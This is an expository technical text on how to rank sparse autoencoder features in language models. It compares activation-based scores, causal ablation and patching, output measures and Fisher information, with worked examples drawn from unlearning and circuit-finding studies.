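# Activation-Based and Gradient-Based Importance Scores for Sparse Autoencoder Features

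## Sparse autoencoder features and the purpose of an importance score

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a weighted sum of directions. It has a dictionary of many thousands of directions and uses perhaps a hundred at a time. A *feature* is one unit of the autoencoder together with its direction, and many features correspond to something a person can name, such as an apostrophe or words beginning with "w". An importance score gives each feature a number, so that someone with 16,000 or 65,000 features can decide which ones to look at, switch off or amplify. Several scores are in use, based on different measurements, and they can rank the same features differently.

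### The hidden state and its decomposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, computes a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and at each layer it holds a vector $h$ for each token, a long list of numbers called the hidden state. In transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, the running version of this vector that every layer takes in and adds to is called the residual stream. Its length is 512 in the small open model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, the two models mainly studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023).

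The individual entries of $h$ are hard to interpret because a single entry or neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more distinct properties of the text than $h$ has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, which is tolerable only if few of them are in use at once. If this explanation is right, every $h$ should be a sum of just a few directions from one large set, and we can search for that set.

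A sparse autoencoder does the looking in two steps. An encoder computes the activations,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a function that turns negative (or merely small) values into zero. A decoder then adds up directions in proportion to the activations. Written out with everything that the sum misses, the hidden state is

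$$h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b + \varepsilon.$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at this token, $d_j$ is its decoder direction, $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term, the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for the model Qwen3-1.7B, with a target of 80 or 160 active features per token. So about 99% or more of the $z_j$ are exactly zero at any one token.

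Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that fires almost only on apostrophes. When they subtracted its term of the sum from the residual stream, the next-token prediction that fell most was "s", as one would expect if the model uses that feature's direction to complete "let's".

Researchers train the autoencoder on a large collection of hidden states while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Training minimises

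$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b.$$

The first term is the squared length of the error term. $S(z)$ penalizes activity, using either the sum of the activations' absolute values (the L1 penalty) or the number of nonzero activations (the L0 penalty), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula does not include the language model's output, so training rewards a feature for making $\hat h$ closer to $h$, whether or not the later layers use its direction. Importance scores therefore need an argument to justify them.

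The decomposition also leaves the scale of each feature open, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out. Doubling $d_j$ and halving $z_j$ leaves the sum unchanged. Under an L1 penalty, training would lengthen the directions, because this allows smaller activations and a smaller penalty for the same reconstruction. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues fix every direction at length one. The activation then contains all the information about scale, as *PhysSAE* (2026) notes for autoencoders on networks that solve physical equations, and $z_j$ is the distance feature $j$ moves the reconstruction. Without this convention, a squared activation would mean little, because doubling $d_j$ and halving $z_j$ would quarter it without changing the reconstruction.

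(Fixing the lengths does not make the dictionary unique. If two underlying properties always occur together in the training data, *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, reconstruction alone has no reliable way to tell them apart. An importance score ranks the features of one particular autoencoder, which need not be "the" features of the model.)

The error term is often too large to ignore. In the autoencoders of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), it accounts for only 1–15% of the variance of the hidden state, but leaving the residual-stream error terms out of the computation severely degraded the model's performance. A milder version of this mismatch appears in the autoencoders studied by He and colleagues, where allowing more active features barely changed how much of the variance of $h$ the reconstruction captured but generally improved the model's text predictions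 when $\hat h$ replaced $h$. Closeness to $h$ is evidently different from usefulness to the rest of the model, for the error term as much as for a feature. An experiment that changed one feature and also dropped the error term $\varepsilon$ would mix up two effects, so *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) defines an intervention on a feature as one that holds the other features and $\varepsilon$ fixed.

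### What a ranking is for

Steering is one use that needs a ranking, because the result depends heavily on the choice of feature. It adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the hidden state to push the model's text towards a concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) compares two features from Google's Gemma 2 models. Amplifying a feature that fires on the word "primary" did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength the model kept repeating "school". Amplifying a feature tied to "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. To make a model refuse requests, He and colleagues picked candidate features by how often and how strongly each one fired on the tokens of a sample refusal.

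Another use is unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. Muhamed and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model while keeping its general knowledge. In their best configuration for biology, they intervened on only 20 of about 16,000 features, so the result depends almost entirely on which 20 are chosen.

The aim of circuit finding is to explain one behaviour by the features that produce it. Marks and colleagues use grammatical agreement as their test case. After "The teacher", for example, a model should give a higher probability to "is" than to "are". Their dictionaries for Pythia-70M are 64 times as wide as the hidden state, which gives 32,768 features at each of many places in the network. Fewer than 100 components (features and error terms) accounted for most of the model's performance on such tasks.

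Sometimes people only want to know which features to read about first. The sample table in Cunningham and colleagues lists the first five features of a dictionary, whose order is arbitrary. The automatically written description of one of them, "actions performed by a subject or object", predicted its activations slightly worse than chance. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), two common ways to inspect a feature are to look at the inputs that activate it most and to intervene along its decoder direction. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) object that current practice relies on the activations and assumes that every feature has a meaning to find there.

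Steering and circuit finding compare *different features on the same data*, for example whether feature 12 matters more than feature 9,000 on that data. Unlearning starts by comparing *the same feature on two datasets*, for example whether feature 12 matters more on papers about pathogens than on ordinary encyclopedia text. A score can be good for one comparison and poor for the other.

For example, suppose that a feature's effect on the output is its average squared activation times its sensitivity, which measures how strongly the later layers respond to the feature's direction. Feature A has an average squared activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 1, while feature B has an average squared activation of 1 and a sensitivity of 10. A ranks first by activation, but B has the larger effect (10 versus 4), which can't be determined from activations alone.

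Feature A has an average squared activation of 4 on the pathogen papers and 0.5 on the encyclopedia. If its sensitivity is the same on both datasets, its effect is eight times as large on the papers, because the unknown sensitivity divides out of the ratio. Muhamed and colleagues derive, under explicit assumptions, that the ratio of one feature's squared activations equals the ratio of its effects, but that activation alone need not rank different features correctly. The assumption of equal sensitivity is about the language model and could fail, for instance if later layers respond to a biology direction in a virology paper but respond much less to it in a football report.

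Practical methods can also start with one comparison and then switch to the other. A ratio of eight can come from 4 against 0.5 or from 0.0008 against 0.0001, so choosing 20 features by ratio alone could include some that hardly ever fire. Muhamed and colleagues therefore first keep the features with a high ratio, then sort those by their squared activation on the hazardous text and take the top of the list. Because the sort compares different features, the sensitivities no longer cancel.

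### Gradients, KL divergence and Fisher information

The remaining scores need some way to express how the output responds to a change in the hidden state. Let $m$ be a single number computed from the output, such as the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is" after "The teacher". With the text held fixed, $m$ is a function of the hidden state at a chosen layer, and its gradient $\nabla m$ is the list of its slopes with respect to each entry of $h$. For a small change $v$,

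$$m(h + v) \approx m(h) + \nabla m \cdot v.$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) gives it with its remainder, which shrinks faster than the length of $v$ as $v$ approaches zero. The approximation is therefore guaranteed to be close only for small changes, and the change from removing a strongly active feature may not be small. The slope of the output along a feature's direction is $\nabla m \cdot d_j$.

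The gradient is attractive because it takes little computation. A forward pass runs the model from input to output and stores the intermediate results, then a backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to $h$. Blondel and Roulet discuss a theorem showing that computing the whole gradient takes at most a constant factor more computation than evaluating the function once, however many entries $h$ has. One backward pass and one multiplication by the decoder matrix give the slopes along all 65,000 directions. Switching the features off one by one would require a separate run of the later layers for each.

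A number like $m$ covers only the tokens that go into it. To compare entire output distributions, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $y$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If a model gives "s" a probability of 0.9 and everything else together 0.1, and an intervention changes both to 0.5, the divergence of the original distribution from the altered one is about 0.37 with natural logarithms, and about 0.51 in the opposite direction. Because the KL divergence is not symmetric, the definition of a score based on it has to specify which distribution comes first.

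Fisher information, the last of the tools, comes from statistics, where it measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown parameter. Let $p(x;\theta)$ be the probability (or density) of an observation $x$ when the parameter has the value $\theta$. Its logarithm, viewed as a function of $\theta$, is the log-likelihood. The Fisher information is the expected squared slope of the log-likelihood:

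$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta}\right)^2\right].$$

Statisticians call the slope itself "the score", a term unrelated to importance scores. The slope's average is zero, so its expected square equals its variance, as *An Introduction to Modern Statistical Learning* (2022) shows.

The simplest case is a one-dimensional Gaussian (a bell curve) with unknown mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood is $-(x-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)$, and its slope in $\mu$ is $(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$. The average of $(x-\mu)^2$ is by definition $\sigma^2$, so

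$$I(\mu) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]}{\sigma^4} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^4} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}.$$

The Fisher information is one over the variance. *Comparison of Accuracy for Methods to Approximate Fisher Information* (2015) gets the same value from the curvature, since the second derivative of this log-likelihood is $-1/\sigma^2$ for every $x$. Each reading from an instrument with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an information of 100, while a standard deviation of 10 gives 0.01.

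If the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ moves by $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which is half the Fisher information times the squared shift. This relation is exact for a Gaussian and approximate for other smooth families of distributions when $\delta$ is small, so we can use Fisher information to estimate how much a small change in a parameter changes a distribution. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) defines its entries as the expected products of pairs of slopes. The matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is a common one-number summary.

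Fisher information is defined with respect to a particular parameter and likelihood. One can treat a feature's decoder weights as the parameters and the reconstructed hidden state as the observation, or treat the hidden state as the parameter and the next token as the observation. Both choices give a Fisher information, but only the second involves the language model's output.

Of the four kinds of score, activation-based scores summarise $z_j$ over a dataset, for example by how often it is above zero or by the average of its square. A causal effect is how far the output moves when we change or remove the feature and run the rest of the model. Attribution estimates this effect from a gradient, by multiplying the change in the feature's activation by the output's slope along the feature's decoder direction. The decoder Fisher trace sums the Fisher information about the entries of $d_j$, under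 a stated probability model of the autoencoder's reconstruction.

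## Scores computed from activations

Run a language model over a dataset of $N$ tokens and pass each hidden state through the autoencoder's encoder. The result is an activation $z_{j,t}$ for every feature $j$ at every token $t$. Four ways of turning the $N$ activations of one feature into a score are common:

$$\text{frequency}_j = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{t : z_{j,t} > 0\}, \qquad \text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t z_{j,t},$$

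$$\text{maximum}_j = \max_t z_{j,t}, \qquad \text{mean square}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t z_{j,t}^2.$$

The mean square is the squared-activation score. (Several papers call the frequency "sparsity", which is confusing, since a feature with a high "sparsity" is then one that fires often.)

The mean and the mean square include a zero for every token where the feature does not fire, so each equals the firing frequency times the average activation, or average squared activation, over the tokens where it does. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 10 has a mean of 0.1 and a mean square of 1. A feature that fires on every token with an activation of 1 has the same mean square but ten times the mean.

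Here are two invented features over the same ten tokens:

| Feature | Activations | Frequency | Mean | Maximum | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Common | 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The common feature ranks first by frequency and by mean, and the rare one ranks first by maximum and by mean square. If the rare feature had reached only 4, its mean square would be 1.6 and the common feature would rank first by mean square too, but the rare feature would still rank first by maximum.

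Scoring rare features takes a lot of data. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 independent tokens misses it about 37% of the time, and all four scores are then zero. The maximum can also only grow as the dataset grows, so maxima from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, avoid this problem by using 176,000 tokens from each of two sources. One of their features, which fires on text about evolution and natural selection, reaches 10.88 on material from a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge and 2.6 on ordinary web text, where it responds to similar topics more weakly.

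### What the square measures

Removing feature $j$ at one token, with everything else held fixed, changes the hidden state by $-z_j d_j$, which has squared length $z_j^2$. The squared-activation score is exactly the average of this squared length over the dataset, and it needs no assumptions about the language model.

It is close to, but not the same as, the damage to the reconstruction. After the removal, the error term is $\varepsilon + z_j d_j$ instead of $\varepsilon$, so the squared error rises by

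$$\lVert \varepsilon + z_j d_j \rVert^2 - \lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 = z_j^2 + 2 z_j\,(d_j \cdot \varepsilon).$$

The second term is zero only if the existing reconstruction error is perpendicular to the feature's direction. If the autoencoder overshoots along $d_j$, the term is negative, and removing the feature increases the squared error by less than $z_j^2$.

The activation-based scores in this section do not depend on the layers after the autoencoder. Replacing those layers with random ones would leave every score unchanged on the same text. An additional assumption is therefore needed to relate these scores to the model's output.

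### Rescaling

Some scores depend on the length-one convention more than others. Without it, one could multiply feature $j$'s encoder weights and bias by a positive number $c$ and divide its decoder direction by $c$. If the encoder uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the reconstruction and the feature's frequency stay the same, but its mean and maximum activation scale by $c$ and its mean squared activation by $c^2$. With $c = 10$, a feature could rise from the middle of a ranking by mean squared activation to the top while contributing the same amount to the reconstruction.

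Instead of fixing the lengths, one can multiply each activation by the length of its direction, since the product $z_j \lVert d_j \rVert$ is the same for every choice of $c$. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) do this in *Neuralyzing the Trace*. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) include the same factor in their definition of an activation.

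The length also depends on the units of the hidden state. Zehavi and colleagues standardise the hidden state before encoding it, dividing each entry by its standard deviation. A step of length one in those coordinates can be long or short in the original hidden state, depending on which entries it changes. Their product therefore measures movement relative to the usual variation of each entry. To give the distance that the later layers receive, each entry of the step would have to be multiplied by its standard deviation before the length is computed.

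Rescaling a feature's activations by a constant $c$ doesn't change the ratio of its mean squared activations on two datasets, since $c^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. It can, however, change the feature's rank when different features are sorted by their mean squared activations.

### Contrasts between two datasets

A feature that responds to commas will score highly on nearly any text, so to find features specific to a topic, unlearning methods compare a feature's activations on a *forget set*, which contains the knowledge to remove, with its activations on a *retain set* of ordinary text. When the texts are labeled, people also use correlations, differences between class means, or a statistical test for each feature, as Guo and colleagues describe.

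Farrell and colleagues compute how often each feature fires on a hazardous-biology corpus and on Wikipedia text, discard every feature that fires on more than a set fraction of the Wikipedia tokens (for example 1%), and rank the rest by how often they fire on the biology corpus. They then intervene on the top $N$ features. The ranking ignores activation strength, so an activation of 0.01 counts as much as one of 10.

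Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the unlearning method of Muhamed and colleagues, replaces frequencies with mean squares:

1. Compute the forget score $F_j$, the mean of $z_j^2$ over all tokens of the forget set.
2. Compute the retain score $R_j$, the same mean over the retain set.
3. Divide them to get the importance ratio, $F_j / \max(R_j, \delta)$. The small constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero for features that never fire on the retain set.
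4. Keep the features whose ratio is at or above a chosen percentile of all the ratios. With the 95th percentile and 16,000 features, about 800 remain.
5. Sort those by forget score and take the top few, usually 10 to 30.

The stated justification for squaring activations is that the mean square is proportional to the Fisher information of a feature's decoder weights under one model, and to the effect of removing the feature under another.

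The two rules can disagree. Suppose feature P fires on 20% of forget tokens and 0.5% of retain tokens, always with an activation of 1. Feature Q fires on 5% of forget tokens with an activation of 6, and on 2% of retain tokens with an activation of 0.5. The frequency rule with a 1% threshold keeps P but rejects Q, because Q fires on too many retain tokens. By mean squares, Q ranks above P on both forget score (1.8 versus 0.2) and ratio (360 versus 40). Q's activations on retain tokens are weak, so they add little to its retain mean square.

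The cuts also differ in that a 1% frequency limit is absolute, while a percentile is relative. The rule therefore returns features even when no topic distinguishes the forget set from the retain set, and its output doesn't reveal the problem. If the two sets were random halves of one encyclopedia, about 800 of the 16,000 features would still pass a 95th-percentile cut, and step 5 would still return 20 of them.

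Both rules have been popular in later work. *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for comparing autoencoders, uses the frequency rule in its unlearning test and varies the retain threshold and the number of features. An autoencoder's result is the lowest accuracy on the hazardous questions among the settings that leave general knowledge nearly intact. A poor result could therefore mean that the autoencoder lacks suitable features or that the frequency rule didn't pick the ones it has.

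In *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) select features with the squared-activation rule, which they credit to Muhamed and colleagues, and use the selected directions to constrain fine-tuning of the model's weights. They also plot the forget scores of the top ten and bottom ten features, and argue that the large gap shows the top features carry information about the topic. I give the gap no weight as evidence for this, because they chose the two groups by forget score.

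Other methods contrast means instead of mean squares. Zehavi and colleagues divide a feature's mean activation on one target by its mean on background text and keep every feature above a threshold. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, who work on image generators, borrow a difference from an earlier method called SAeUron:

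$$\frac{\mu_j(C)}{\sum_k \mu_k(C)} - \frac{\mu_j(\neg C)}{\sum_k \mu_k(\neg C)}.$$

Here $\mu_j(C)$ is feature $j$'s mean activation on images that contain the concept, and $\mu_j(\neg C)$ is its mean on images that don't. Each fraction is the feature's share of all activation. A feature whose share rises from 2% to 5% scores 0.03, while one whose share rises from 0.01% to 0.1% scores only 0.0009, although a ratio would rank the second much higher (10 against 2.5). Using the difference therefore lowers the rank of features that rarely fire, which the squared-activation rule does only through its final sort. The difference does less to lower the rank of features that are active everywhere, and Kim and colleagues separately remove the features that fire most often.

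### Does the squared-activation rule select better features?

Muhamed and colleagues compared selecting features by squared activation with selecting them by frequency. Both versions used static clamping, which sets a selected feature to a fixed negative value wherever it fires. They tried 20 and 30 features and clamp values from 10 to 500, with a 95th-percentile cutoff for the squared-activation rule and a 1% retain threshold for the frequency rule. They tested forgetting with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where lower accuracy means more forgetting. Accuracy was 8% lower on average with the squared-activation rule than with the frequency rule, and accuracy on general-knowledge questions was comparable.

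This result is decent evidence for the rule as a whole, but it doesn't show that squaring alone is responsible. The rules differ in both the statistic and how they use the retain set, and no version of the experiment ranks features by frequency ratio or applies a fixed threshold to mean squares. The number of features may also have mattered. When the same researchers tuned the frequency method separately for biology, it worked best with five features, whereas this comparison used 20 and 30.

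The method's headline results are weaker evidence about the score, because they also depend on a classifier. For each input, the classifier computes the fraction of tokens on which at least one selected feature fires, regardless of strength. If the fraction exceeds a threshold calibrated on the retain set, the method clamps the selected features at every token; otherwise it does not intervene. On cybersecurity questions, with the unmodified model at 100%, the full method reduced accuracy to 26.7%, compared with 52.7% for the method of Farrell and colleagues. The classifier accounts for an unknown part of that gap.

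Another of their experiments suggests that the part could be large. Muhamed and colleagues searched a public database of written feature descriptions for "Biology" and "Cybersecurity" and took the top 20 results for each, without computing any score. These features also outperformed the static frequency method when the classifier's threshold was tuned. So this classifier can produce good unlearning without squared activations.

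### The case for activation-based scores

These scores are practical because they take little compute. They need only forward passes, which can stop at the layer where the autoencoder sits. Muhamed and colleagues work at layer 3 of a 26-layer model, so most of the network need not run during scoring. One pass over the data covers every feature. The mean square requires storing only a running sum for each feature and a count of tokens. If a new unlearning request arrives, its sums and counts can be added to the old ones without keeping the earlier texts. The method remained stable over four such requests on separate portions of a news corpus.

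Activation-based scores also don't require choosing an output, whereas a gradient-based score has to start from some number computed from the model's output. Farrell and colleagues tried a gradient-based score as an alternative to activation frequencies. For each question, they used the score of the correct answer minus the average score of the wrong ones. On one of their two models, this did slightly better at finding features with few side effects. However, they also tested the candidate features by clamping them and discarded those that harmed unrelated answers, so the improvement may not come from the gradient. They note that the gradient method does not require separate forget and retain datasets, while the frequency method carries less risk of overfitting to the particular questions.

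A contrastive score depends on the choice of datasets in the same way that a gradient-based score depends on the choice of output. If the forget set consists of research papers and the retain set of encyclopedia articles, a feature for citations or for the phrasing of a methods section can have as high a ratio as a feature for viruses. Adding biology papers on harmless subjects to the retain set would lower the ratio of the citation feature, and probably the ratios of some general biology features.

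## Causal effects of removing, clamping or amplifying a feature

To measure a feature's causal effect, one changes its activation, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. The result therefore depends on the layers that activation-based scores leave out. The change can take several forms, and each adds some multiple of the feature's decoder direction to the hidden state:

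| Intervention | New activation | Edit to $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | 0 | $-z_j d_j$ |
| Mean-ablation | $r_j$, the feature's average over a dataset | $(r_j - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Clamping | a fixed value $c$ | $(c - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Patching | $z'_j$, the feature's activation on another prompt | $(z'_j - z_j)\,d_j$ |
| Steering | $z_j + \alpha$ | $\alpha\, d_j$ |

Amplifying a feature means steering with a positive $\alpha$ or clamping the feature to a high value. The causal effect on one input is $m(h + \Delta) - m(h)$, where $\Delta$ is the edit to $h$ and $m$ is a number computed from the output.

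These edits change $h$ directly, so they keep the error term $\varepsilon$, as Muhamed and colleagues require. The effect of dropping it could easily be much larger than the feature's own. If $h$ has a squared length of 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ accounts for 10% of it, dropping $\varepsilon$ moves the hidden state by about 32, while removing a feature with an activation of 5 moves it by only 5. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removes features from the reconstruction instead of from $h$. If both runs use the reconstruction, the loss of $\varepsilon$ no longer counts as part of the feature's effect, but the later layers then receive a degraded input.

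Keeping the error term $\varepsilon$ means that any trace of a concept in it survives the ablation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, check for this with a whole dictionary at once. They replace the reconstruction with its average, keep $\varepsilon$, and compare the damage with that caused by replacing the entire hidden state with its average. If the first does much less damage than the second, $\varepsilon$ contains information the task needs.

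### Reference values, positions and inputs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean-ablation slightly more principled than zero-ablation, because zero has no special meaning for most activations inside a model. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that sparse autoencoder features are an exception, since their default value is zero. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens with an activation of 10, its mean is 0.1. Mean-ablation lowers it by 9.9 on those tokens and raises it by 0.1 on the other 99%, so the result partly measures the effect of inserting the feature where it was absent.

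Clamping can also raise a feature's activation in some contexts and lower it in others. For example, a clamp at 3 lowers an activation of 8 and raises an activation of 1. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids this by steering, which adds the same vector in every context.

Whether a feature appears to matter can depend on the value it is clamped to. Farrell and colleagues clamped their evolution feature while the model answered a question about bacteria in captive bats. Without clamping, the model gave the correct answer, "A", a probability above 0.99. Clamping the feature to 0 (zero-ablation) or to −5 made no noticeable difference. Between −10 and −15 the probability of "A" began to fall, and by about −20 the model gave "C" a probability above 0.99. The loss on ordinary web text hardly changed over this range.

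The second result needs careful interpretation because an activation of −20 never occurs naturally. In a later test with several features, Farrell and colleagues kept the rule for *when* to intervene but replaced the decoder directions with those of random features. Unlearning became much worse on one model but not on the other, which is the model in the bat example. For that model, a large change to the activations at the right tokens may be enough, whatever its direction.

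The effect also depends on which tokens one edits. Guo and colleagues ablate features at every position except the first, but steer only at the final one. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a feature that fires only on "Turkey" could matter a lot, but zero-ablating it at the final token would have no effect.

The measured effect of removing a feature also depends on the inputs. Guo and colleagues removed one feature from Gemma-2-9B on three prompts about national languages. The probability of "Turkish" rose from 0.349 to 0.403, "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462, and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629. All three answers are correct, so the feature was lowering the probability of the correct answer on these prompts. The average effect over a dataset depends on how many of its prompts are like these.

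Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to ablation because a pair of prompts can isolate one property. Swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" tests for features that distinguish the landmarks. A feature for "a city comes next" may have the same activation on both prompts. Patching it would then change nothing, although ablating it could considerably damage the model's output. Patching also tends to keep the model closer to states it normally reaches.

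### Choosing the output measure

Suppose a model has read "The teacher" and we remove one of two invented features. Feature V responds when a verb is about to come, and feature S responds to singular subjects. The probabilities of the other words stay in the same proportion to one another.

| | "is" | "are" | Other words | Change in log-probability of "is" | Change in log-probability of "is" minus "are" | KL divergence |
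|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | | | |
| Without V | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Without S | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.98 | 0.05 |

V ranks first by KL divergence (with the original distribution as the first argument) and by the log-probability of "is". S ranks first by the difference in log-probability between the two verbs, which V doesn't affect. S is therefore the feature to find when studying grammatical agreement, while V is the one to find when looking for the features that most disturb the model's predictions.

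The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this logit difference most when measures disagree. It is roughly linear in contributions to the hidden state, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probabilities near 1 are particularly insensitive to changes in logits. With two possible answers, cutting the logit difference from 10 to 5 lowers the favoured answer's probability only from 0.99995 to 0.993. So a zero-ablation that leaves a probability above 0.99, as in the bat example, may still have moved the logits somewhat.

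The logit difference can shrink just because an edit breaks the model and flattens its predictions, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's log-probability separately. They advise against using accuracy for exploratory work, since it misses changes too small to flip the answer. None of the three ablations on the language prompts changed the top-ranked answer, so the feature has no effect when measured by accuracy.

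The loss is the negative log-probability of the actual next token. If the text had been sampled from the unedited model, the average rise in loss after an edit would equal the KL divergence of the original distribution from the edited one. On human-written text the two can differ, and an edit can even lower the loss.

The measure can also be another feature's activation instead of the model's final output. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists that included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but they did not explain how the model computes it. Mueller reran their method with that feature's activation as the measure and found earlier features for particular numbers, for commas in number lists and for increasing sequences, some of which were not in the original circuit.

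*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the measure or the intervention method could lead to different conclusions about a model. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run.

### Signed and absolute effects

Let $e_j(x)$ be the effect of removing feature $j$ on input $x$. One can average either $e_j(x)$ or its absolute value, $|e_j(x)|$, over the dataset. Suppose removing one feature lowers the log-probability of the correct answer by 2 on half the inputs and raises it by 2 on the other half, while removing another lowers it by 0.5 on every input. The first feature looks irrelevant if we compare the signed averages, which are 0 and −0.5, but it has the larger absolute average, 2 compared with 0.5.

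Taking the absolute value *after* averaging doesn't help, because positive and negative effects have already cancelled. Marks and colleagues average effects across examples and keep features whose average effect is large in magnitude, which could discard the first feature above. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which steering effects varied across inputs and sometimes opposed the intended direction, so cancellation is a realistic concern.

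Absolute averages have the opposite problem. Small erratic effects accumulate instead of cancelling, which favours features that fire on many inputs, and the average no longer shows whether removing the feature helps or hurts. KL divergence has the same problems. Computing both averages is useful. If a feature has a large absolute average but a signed average near zero, it is worth splitting the dataset by the sign of the effect and comparing the two groups of inputs.

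### Redundant features

Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Either rock alone would break it, so the bottle still breaks if only one rock is removed, and a test that removes one rock at a time would identify neither as a cause.

Here is the same situation with two features that both have an activation of 1, next to two other ways in which they could combine:

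| How the output $m$ depends on the features | Remove one | Remove both | Add one where both are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: $3\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| They add up: $1.5 z_1 + 1.5 z_2$ | −1.5 | −3 | +1.5 |
| Both are needed: $3\max(0, z_1 + z_2 - 1)$ | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In the first row, ranking by single ablations puts both features at the bottom, although the model loses the behaviour entirely when both are removed. Mueller therefore recommends inserting features where they are inactive as well as removing them where they are active. Insertion alone would miss the features in the last row.

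A zero result from single ablation doesn't show that the model makes no use of the feature. A large result is evidence that the feature was necessary on the inputs tested when the rest of the model was intact, but not that it would be sufficient by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that another feature might compensate on a different distribution of inputs. Steering provides evidence about whether a feature is sufficient in a given context. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recounts that Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the Golden Gate Bridge when Anthropic amplified a feature for the bridge. This shows the effect of the feature's direction at high strength, but not that the model needs the feature to discuss the bridge in ordinary text.

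*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, reports that in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The proposed explanation is redundancy, since an autoencoder can split one concept across several features. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, also take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% for an ablation to detect. Mueller (2024) knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of fully redundant causes acting at the same time, and expected the effects of most shared causes to add together.

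Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how well the effects of removing features add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one token and removed random subsets, keeping the error term and everything else fixed. They fitted an additive model, with one effect per feature, to 256 subsets and tested its predictions on 128 others. It left some variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of language model, layer and task, but often only a little. For grammatical agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2%. Across 18 main settings, the additive predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the measured outputs, and adding a term for each pair of features raised it to 0.996.

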